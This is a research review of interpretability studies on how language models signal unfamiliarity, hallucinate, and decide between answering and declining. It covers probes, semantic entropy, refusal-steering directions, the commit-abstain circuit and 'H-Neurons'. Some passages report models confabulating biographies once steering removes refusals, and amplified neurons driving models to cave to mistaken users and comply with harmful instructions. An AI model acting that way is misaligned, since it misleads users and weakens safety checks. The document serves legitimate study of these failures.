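In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tried to measure more directly how much a model knows. They trained probes, called KEEN, on the model's vectors for an entity's name. Before the model generates any text, the probes estimate how accurately it will answer questions about that entity. The scores also predict how factual a longer text about the entity will be, and they reflect how the model hedges and how fine-tuning changes its knowledge.

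KEEN's score is more useful than a signal that only indicates whether a name is familiar, because it estimates how many facts about the entity the model can produce. But KEEN gives only one score per entity, so it can't distinguish the model's correct answers about that entity from its wrong ones. If a model answers 70% of questions about a player correctly, the ideal score is 0.7 for every question about that player, including those the model gets wrong.

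Such a score can still look like an excellent detector of individual errors. Suppose that a model gets 90% of facts right for half the entities in a test and 10% right for the other half. A score that only identifies which half an entity belongs to has an AUROC of 0.90:

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

The first term covers pairs in which the correct fact is about a well-known entity and the incorrect one is about a poorly known entity. The second covers ties, where the score does no better than chance. A right and a wrong answer about the *same* entity would always tie, so this detector could not tell them apart.

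Cheang and colleagues based one of their detectors on this approach, training a probe on the name's last token. The detector had an AUROC of 0.91 for unassociated errors and 0.65 for associated ones, as one would expect if its score reflects knowledge of an entity much better than the truth of an answer.

### Signals about a particular fact

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal about individual facts. They started with 1,000 entities of each of four types: football players, films, cities and songs. Of the 3,669 entities in the final data for Gemma 2 2B, 1,865 were partly known, meaning the model could recall at least one fact about the entity but not at least one other. The half-known entity explanation is mainly about entities like these. Ferrando and colleagues labelled whole entities, so an entity counted as known if the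 model got two facts about it right, however many others it got wrong.

Roughly, they labelled a fact as known if more of its correct tokens ranked in the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. This gave 7,380 known and 7,268 forgotten facts. A probe on the last token before the answer separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.896 and an accuracy of 82%, compared with 51% for the baseline.

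That result is weaker evidence about truth than it looks. A fact can count as known even if the model would give a different answer, because the correct answer only has to be among the model's top 500 tokens. If a model answers "Chicago" to the question about Obama's birthplace, "Honolulu" is very likely to be in the top 500, so the fact would count as known and the probe would learn to group this error with correct answers. Dropping the facts between the two groups also makes the task easier.

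As the invented example above shows, an AUROC of 0.90 can also come entirely from differences between entities. Differences between questions could contribute too, for instance if the model knows songs' genres more often than their release dates. To show that the probe detects a signal about individual facts, Tamoyan and colleagues would need to report how well it ranks facts of the same kind about the same entity, or about entities the model knows equally well.

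In one robustness test that hints at the problem, Tamoyan and colleagues put extra text before the prompt and kept the probe unchanged. An unrelated sentence lowered the probe's accuracy from 82% to 79%, while other facts about the same entity lowered it to 65%. They suggest that the extra text dilutes the signal. Alternatively, these facts may make the entity look better known than it is, which would mislead a probe that relies partly on how much the model knows about the entity.

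Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a latent that predicts wrong answers, using a different method than the one they used to find the entity latents. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, which is older than the Gemma 2 models in their other experiments. They excluded questions the model declined to answer, then compared latents' activations before correct and incorrect answers. They took these activations from the last token before the answer, where the residual stream could contain information about the whole question.

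For each latent and entity type, they calculated

t = (mean before correct answers − mean before errors) / standard error of the difference

and chose the latent that separated the two groups most consistently across films, cities and songs. They left out players because the model declined almost all of those questions. On new questions, the latent predicted errors with an AUROC of 73.2 on a 100-point scale, or 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active where information is missing, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

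This latent gives better evidence that a model has a signal related to errors than the entity latents do, because the labels concern the answers the model gave, and every error in the test was a wrong answer the model gave instead of declining. But the signal could still come mostly from obscure entities. If the test contained many unassociated errors, a score that detected only those could easily reach 0.73.

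### Signals in the answer itself

A detector can also read a model's activations while the model writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) classify the entities in an answer as supported or hallucinated. They trained their main detectors on both long answers and short answers to trivia questions. They tested them on 2,000 prompts for long answers, and on medical questions and mathematics, which were not in the training data.

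In the long answers, each labelled entity gets its own score, so the detector can mark one name as doubtful and accept another in the same response. In trivia, only the entity that answers the question counts. The mathematics problems contain no such entities, so the highest score on any token becomes the score for the whole response.

This approach tests entities in the answer, whereas the familiarity probes test the entity in the question. It could help detect some confabulations, such as when a model invents the title of a paper by a famous researcher, because the researcher's name is familiar but the title may not be. Recognition alone wouldn't catch the Chicago error, because Chicago is a familiar city. The detector would also need information about whether the city fits the question.

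*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) supports the idea that the best place to look for signs that an answer is true depends on the entity. The truth signal came mainly from the question for popular entities and more often from the generated answer for less popular ones. Answers whose signal came mainly from the question were also more accurate. This fits the recall account, in which a familiar name provides much of the signal. The two accounts would conflict only if the question-based signal could reliably separate correct answers from associated errors.

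### Comparing repeated answers

Semantic entropy doesn't require access to a model's activations. Researchers sample several answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing. If p_c is the share of answers in group *c*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

With five answers, semantic entropy is 0 if they all agree, 0.95 if three agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, and 1.61 if all five differ. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

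*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* compares this measure with a familiarity probe that reads the prompt before the model answers. For each model, one test separates 240 real entities from 80 invented ones. The other uses only the real entities and predicts whether most of five sampled answers were wrong. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Real or invented: probe | Real or invented: semantic entropy | Wrong answers: probe | Wrong answers: semantic entropy |
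|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.805 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.903 | 0.585 | 0.722 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.859 | 0.480 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.871 | 0.477 | 0.409 | 0.761 |

The probe was clearly better at telling real entities from invented ones in every model. Semantic entropy gave more consistent results in detecting wrong answers, but that comparison is much less certain. Qwen3 answered mostly correctly about only seven of its 240 entities, so its score of 0.914 depends on those seven. In each model, the gap between the two best methods tested was too small to rule out chance.

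Gemma-4's 0.409 comes from the way the judge scored refusals and is not evidence that familiarity predicts errors. The judge counted about 88% of refusals as correct, and Gemma-4 refused mostly when it was unfamiliar with the entity, so unfamiliar entities appeared to have more correct answers. Among the 149 entities that Gemma-4 did answer about, only 13 had mostly correct answers, too few for a useful estimate.

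Semantic entropy predicted errors about the athletes in the earlier Bielik study with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. These results cover all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, so they aren't comparable with the probe's results for famous athletes alone. Semantic entropy also separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93, which could account for much of how well it predicted errors.

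A model can repeat the same mistake, so its answers can agree without being true. Brzezinka found that average semantic entropy for the famous athletes fell from 0.91 in the smallest Bielik model to 0.26 in the largest. The largest model was more consistent, even when the answer it repeated contained an invented detail. A strong association between Obama and Chicago could likewise lead a model to answer "Chicago" five times out of five.

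Cheang and colleagues tested this weakness by sampling five answers to each question. The consistency of the answers separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84 in Llama, but only 0.62 for associated errors. Consistency is a different measure from familiarity, but both work poorly on false answers that training has made the model likely to produce.

### Which results conflict

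Most of these studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they count different things as errors. If a model answered that Obama was born in Chicago, the studies would treat the question as follows:

| Study | How it would class the case |
|---|---|
| Cheang and colleagues | An associated error, if the answer depended strongly on Obama's name |
| Brzezinka, real against invented | A real person, whatever the model answers |
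| Gottesman and Geva | One wrong answer, lowering Obama's overall score |
| Tamoyan and colleagues | A known fact, if "Honolulu" ranks high enough |
| Ferrando and colleagues, uncertainty latent | A wrong answer |
| Obeso and colleagues | A hallucinated entity |

The Bielik and KEEN results are compatible with the recall account, because a name's activations can show that the name is familiar, or even how much the model knows about the entity, without showing whether the next answer is true. Tamoyan and colleagues' measurements are also compatible with it, but their labels don't support their broader claim that the model registers whether it will recall each fact correctly.

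Yuksekgonul and others had proposed detecting factual errors from the model's attention to the entity, assuming that stronger attention indicates a more reliable answer. That assumption conflicts with Cheang and colleagues' finding that in Llama's middle layers, attention carried about as much information from the name when the model made associated errors as when it answered correctly. So although low attention can be a sign that the model has little to draw on, high attention doesn't show that it has retrieved the right fact.

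Ferrando's uncertainty latent and Obeso's detector could still contain a signal about truth beyond recall, because their labels count the Chicago answer as wrong. Their overall scores don't show whether they do, because those scores combine errors about familiar and unfamiliar entities. Researchers could test each detector on right and wrong answers about the same person, across many people and with balanced question types. A detector that only registered how well the model knew each person would score 0.5. The partly known entities in Tamoyan and colleagues' data would suit this test if the labels came from the model's own answers.

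## From an internal signal to the decision to answer

A model's activations can mark a name as unfamiliar while the model answers as if the name were familiar. Brzezinka sampled 2,520 answers about athletes from the four Bielik models, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. Yet in all four models, the activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly.

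Both refusals came from the largest model, which has 11 billion weights. A keyword search had missed them and flagged a song title instead, so Brzezinka had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify every answer.

The prompt asked for a single sentence, which may have discouraged declining. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-4-12B received the same prompts and declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. The smaller Gemma-4 model did not decline all five times for any athlete. Brzezinka did not test whether Bielik would decline more often if the prompt invited it to.

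### Which models decline

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* also counts refusals in its test of 240 real and 80 invented entities, with five answers about each.

| Model | Declined, real entities | Declined, invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |

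How often Gemma-4 refused to answer depended heavily on the type of entity. It refused 64% of the time for real writers, 58% for athletes and 52% for musicians, but only 3% for cities. If it refused as rarely for invented cities as for real ones, it must have refused about 81% of the time for invented people.

Brzezinka attributes the gap to a policy of caution about biographies, which adds to the effect of familiarity. The questions about people may also be harder. A model can describe almost any Polish place name as a town in Poland and have a fair chance of being right, but even a vague description of a person has to include a profession.

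Some refusals to answer questions about people may have little to do with knowledge. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared knowledge refusals with refusals for safety or privacy reasons. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts. In a typical set, one prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number and another for a real private individual's. The other two change the target so that the model should answer. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in activations between the prompts the model refused and their matched controls.

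In all six models tested, the two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained on safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports partly shared directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety. Some of Gemma-4's refusals to answer questions about people could therefore be privacy refusals. But it declined far more often for obscure athletes than for famous ones, so familiarity seems to matter too.

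Although Gemma-4 declined so often, the answers it did give were unreliable. They were right 0% of the time about the least popular tenth of real entities and 25% of the time about the most popular tenth.

### Steering Gemma-4's refusals

Gemma-4-12B was the only one of these models with enough refusals to study, so Brzezinka used it to test whether familiarity affects declining. The first direction he built was the average activation for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones, at layer 30 of 48. He then changed the residual stream *x* at that layer to

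x_new = x + α · rms(x) · d,  rms(x) = ‖x‖ / √3840

Here *d* has length 1 and *x* has 3,840 values, so the push is |α|/62 times as long as *x*, or 13% of its length at α = 8 and 39% at α = −24. These pushes are much smaller than those in Ferrando and colleagues' refusal experiments, which were about twice the vector's length. But Brzezinka applied them at every position, including while the model wrote its answer, so their effects could accumulate.

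A second direction, from layer 44, was the average activation for unfamiliar athletes the model declined to describe, minus the average for unfamiliar athletes it described anyway.

| Athletes | Declined without steering | With the familiarity direction | With the late refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 100% (towards "unfamiliar", α = −24) | No effect |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% (towards "familiar", α = 8) | 40% (away from refusal, α = −12) |
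| Invented | 64% | 0% (towards "familiar", α = 8) | 31% (away from refusal, α = −12) |

Pushing the model towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes combined from 73% to zero. Coherent answers rose from 27% to 100%, so the model was now inventing biographies for all of these athletes. Sampling five answers at random instead of taking the most likely one gave nearly the same results.

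The random controls never produced a refusal, which supports the claim that the push towards "unfamiliar" has a specific effect. But they also removed the refusals the model would normally have given, because they made the text incoherent. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, they made every output incoherent. Since refusals disappeared under both the random controls and the push towards "familiar", the evidence that this push is special is that its text stayed coherent. A better control would be another meaningful direction, since Shih and colleagues found that such directions can reproduce a steering effect when random ones can't.

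The late direction is largely distinct from the familiarity direction. Their cosine similarity is −0.14, which is well outside the usual range for random pairs but far from the ±1 of a shared axis. Among unfamiliar athletes, the familiarity score poorly predicted which ones the model would decline to describe (an AUROC of about 0.6), while probes on the late layers reached 0.96 to 0.98. But steering familiarity also changed refusals in this group, so a direction can control refusals when steered even though its ordinary variation explains few of them.

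Pushing *towards* refusal at layer 44 raised the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes by only 5 to 7 percentage points. Brzezinka suggests that the rate was already close to its maximum, but this can't explain why the push had no effect for famous athletes, whom the model declined to describe only 24% of the time. The few layers after layer 44 may not do enough computation to turn an answer into a refusal.

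Each group had only 42 athletes, so a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Brzezinka also tested both directions on the same athletes he had used to build them. In a partial check, a familiarity direction built from some of the athletes separated the others almost as well (AUROC 0.800, compared with 0.802), but he did not steer the model on held-out athletes. As noted earlier, steering the model while it writes also does not establish what its own familiarity signal does.

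An obvious next experiment would be to push Bielik's internal signal towards "unfamiliar". If Bielik began declining to answer, the connection between familiarity and refusal would already exist, and the natural signal would be too weak to trigger a refusal. If nothing happened, the connection would probably be missing.

### Measuring the choice between answering and declining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this connection by looking for the attention heads and MLPs that tip a model towards answering or declining, without starting from a familiarity signal. They examined ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights, two each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families.

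They first collected tokens that begin phrases such as "I don't know" or "insufficient evidence". Every other token counts as the start of an answer. If z_t is the logit of token *t* at the end of the prompt, the commit-abstain margin is

Δ = (highest z_t among answering tokens) − (highest z_t among abstaining tokens)

A positive margin means that the model favours answering. The sign matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

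Much as Chughtai and colleagues did with single logits, the researchers divided the margin among the components that write to the residual stream:

Δ = κ + Σ_k v_k,  v_k = (u_c − u_a) · o_k

Here *o_k* is the output of component *k*, *u_c* and *u_a* are the vectors that convert the final stream into the logits of the two competing tokens, and κ collects the remaining terms. A component with a positive *v_k* pushes towards answering. This calculation holds the final normalisation fixed and counts only a component's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

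The test questions came from three datasets. One contains questions with no definite answer, another pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and the third leaves out a document needed to answer a multi-step question. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

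The models made mistakes in both directions. In the paper's intervention experiments, the margin favoured answering for 29.6% of unanswerable questions and declining for 32.0% of answerable ones. On these datasets, the models had trouble telling the two kinds of question apart but showed no general bias towards answering.

### Finding the components

To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues placed a gate on every attention head and MLP. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the gates:

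1. They trained all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, they continued training while adding pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed closed were labelled abstention-promoting.
3. From the same starting point, they added pressure to close every gate instead. Components whose gates stayed open were labelled commitment-promoting.

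Components whose gates simply followed the pressure mattered little. The rest formed the commit-abstain circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%). About a quarter of the circuit's components were MLPs.

A gate stays open, and its component counts as commitment-promoting, if the component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect this difference between questions rather than the direction of a component's push. With invented numbers, a head that adds 1 to the margin when a question is answerable and subtracts 3 when it is not would count as commitment-promoting, although its main effect is to make the model decline when it should.

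The ablation results fit this reading. Removing the components labelled commitment-promoting made models switch from declining to answering much more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). It also reduced the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing random components. So much of the model's ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones depends on this group. Removing the abstention-promoting components also made models answer more often, as their name suggests, but barely changed the AUROC.

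### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen and colleagues added up the contributions to the margin layer by layer. Through the first 80% of the layers, the total moved towards answering, whether the model eventually declined correctly or answered an unanswerable question. It then dropped sharply when the model declined. When the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the drop that followed was too small to tip it towards declining. For one unanswerable question put to Qwen 3.5 4B, the final margin was 3.25 in favour of answering.

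The researchers conclude that models build up commitment early and don't correct it enough later. But the early rise occurs in both errors and correct refusals, so it can't be what separates them. The difference appears in the last fifth of the network. This agrees with the Gemma-4 results, where the layers that best predicted individual refusals were also near the end. The results are harder to reconcile with those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seems to decline by default and answer only when something overrides that default. However, Lindsey and colleagues traced features rather than adding up contributions to two competing tokens, so the two methods could describe the same process differently.

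Multiplying the outputs of one group of components by up to three shifted the balance between the two kinds of mistake:

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

The average of the two error rates stays at about 31% in every row. Amplification therefore had roughly the same effect as moving the cut-off for the margin. It changed how often the model answered without making its decisions about when to answer more accurate.

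At much higher strengths, the results became asymmetric. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated wrong refusals, but even when the abstention-promoting components were amplified a thousandfold, the model still answered many unanswerable questions. The effect levels off because of normalisation. Once one component's output is much larger than the rest of the stream, increasing it further barely changes the rescaled vector. Nguyen and colleagues take this asymmetry as evidence that the abstention signal is inherently too weak to guarantee a refusal.

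Another explanation is that such extreme changes break the model. Only a short list of tokens counts as abstaining, so a model that produces nonsense will usually be recorded as having answered. Gemma-4 also stopped declining to answer when random pushes made its text incoherent.

### A policy trained on the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues next trained a small neural network to decide whether a model should answer, using the contributions of 16 to 64 components from the circuit. Across the ten models and three datasets, its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than those based on the sign of the margin. A linear classifier on the same inputs improved on the sign of the margin by 10.6 points.

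Most of this improvement came from reducing wrong refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The published averages are consistent with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. If so, the policy still answered about 24.5% of the unanswerable ones, down from 29.6%, and the reduction in wrong refusals accounts for about four-fifths of the 12.2-point improvement. A stricter cut-off would catch more unanswerable questions but decline more answerable ones.

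The choice of components mattered, since the same kind of network trained on an equal number of components outside the circuit averaged 69.4%, barely better than the margin's 69.2%. But a competing detector trained on full activation vectors averaged 79.2%, so most of the gain did not require finding a circuit. Without further training, the policy beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two new datasets.

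None of the three main datasets tests whether a model is familiar with an entity. A question about an unknowable future or a fact missing from a passage may mention only well-known entities. Heindrich and colleagues found that latents that detect when a passage lacks the answer usually fail to detect unfamiliar people, so different components may handle the two kinds of missing information. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, such as naming the wrong paper by a real researcher, which is the typical mistake about a half-known entity.

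### Neurons associated with hallucination

If a model registers that it lacks an answer and responds anyway, some part of it might promote answering in general. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, claim to have found neurons that do this. They asked six models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining. For each MLP neuron *j*, they measured its share of the layer's output while the model wrote the answer:

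contribution of j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here *h* is the MLP's whole output and *h_j* is the part that neuron contributes. They then trained a linear classifier with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, and called the neurons that predicted wrong answers H-Neurons. These made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model.

On new trivia questions, the classifier was right 70 to 84% of the time, compared with 56 to 68% for one trained on random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as the manufacturer of a made-up medicine, its accuracy was 72 to 97% in five models but 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing. This second test may not measure truth, because no answer about an invented medicine can be true. The responses counted as faithful were presumably refusals, so the classifier may have been distinguishing answers from refusals. In Mistral 7B, a classifier trained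 on random neurons also reached 81% on this test.

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activations of H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when this sacrifices truth or safety. On this view, confabulating about an unknown person and giving in to a mistaken user have a common cause.

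Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the method with stricter labels on two four-billion-weight models in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They could again predict wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia for Gemma 3, but their results did not support the idea of a small, special group of neurons. Of the 22 neurons they selected for Gemma 3, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons they had not selected, and repeating the selection on resampled data often produced a different set. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty keeps one more or less arbitrarily.

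Changing the neurons also had little effect. Switching them off lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in one model and 0.9 in the other. If these neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have reduced errors. But Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, so the drop could mean that the models declined to answer more often or that they lost some facts.

### What post-training contributes

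Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into a chat assistant. Gao and colleagues argue that post-training leaves the source of hallucinations mostly untouched. Classifiers trained on the chat models also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, with an AUROC above 0.86 for the Mistral models on trivia. The weights of H-Neurons changed less during post-training than those of most other neurons. In Mistral Small, their average rank was 0.97, where 1 is the least changed and 0.5 is expected by chance. In some other models, the average was much closer to 0.5.

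This shows that signals related to error exist before post-training, as do Ferrando's entity latents, but it doesn't show that the base model tends to comply. A base model continues a document and has no user to comply with, so the same neurons might reflect something simpler there, such as how strongly the text suggests that a specific name comes next. Post-training could then turn that signal into compliance.

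Whether a model declines seems to depend much more on post-training. Further training on Polish text strengthened the link between familiarity and popularity in the PLLuM models, but they still never declined. Kang and colleagues made a model either decline or guess on unfamiliar questions by changing the rewards. Size may also matter, since only the larger Gemma-4 model declined, but its developers may have trained the two models differently.

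The order of training can also matter. When Son and colleagues taught three chat models safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second, the models became less capable in general and less accurate on factual questions, while the reverse order preserved most of their abilities. The models already had some refusal training, and the extra tuning barely changed the similarity between the two refusal directions in either order. The researchers kept only prompts on which every model behaved as intended, so their results don't explain why a model sometimes fails to decline.

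### Missing knowledge or a signal that goes unused

These results suggest two possible explanations for an invented answer. The model may lack the fact, or be unable to retrieve it, and have no clear signal of this in its activations. Or the signal may be clear but have too little influence on what the model does. Nguyen and colleagues favour the second explanation, describing hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

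The second diagnosis fits well for people a model has never encountered. Bielik's activations mark invented athletes as unfamiliar, but the model still describes them. Gemma-4, a model of similar size, can decline under the same prompt.

A model that acted on the signal would still lack the missing facts. With a perfect policy for deciding when to answer, Qwen3 14B would decline questions about all but seven of the 320 entities in Brzezinka's test. A better policy can reduce the number of false answers, but the number of right answers is still limited by how much the model knows.

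Brzezinka also measured how much familiarity could help with that choice. Suppose a model answers only about the entities it finds most familiar, and average its error rate over every possible cut-off. For Bielik 11B, this average is 0.70, compared with an error rate of 0.84 if it answers about everything. If a share *p* of the entities would get a correct answer, a ranking that put all of these first would score about

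1 − p + p ln p

With *p* = 0.16, this is 0.55, so familiarity provides about half of the possible improvement. A quarter of the test consisted of invented entities, which familiarity is best at ranking last.

The second diagnosis is weaker for half-known entities, because the signal the model would need to act on is much less clear. Probes separated associated errors from correct answers only moderately well, and training Llama to decline in such cases worked poorly on new questions. Nguyen's trained policy had direct access to the relevant components but still answered nearly a quarter of unanswerable questions at its chosen cut-off, so even there the problem isn't only that the model fails to use a clear signal.

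When a model only partly knows an entity, the familiarity signal can itself cause the error. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the wrong paper by Andrej Karpathy, the features that suppress refusal were active because his name was familiar. A stronger link between familiarity and the decision to answer would help Bielik with questions about invented athletes, but it would make Haiku more likely to answer the question about Karpathy.
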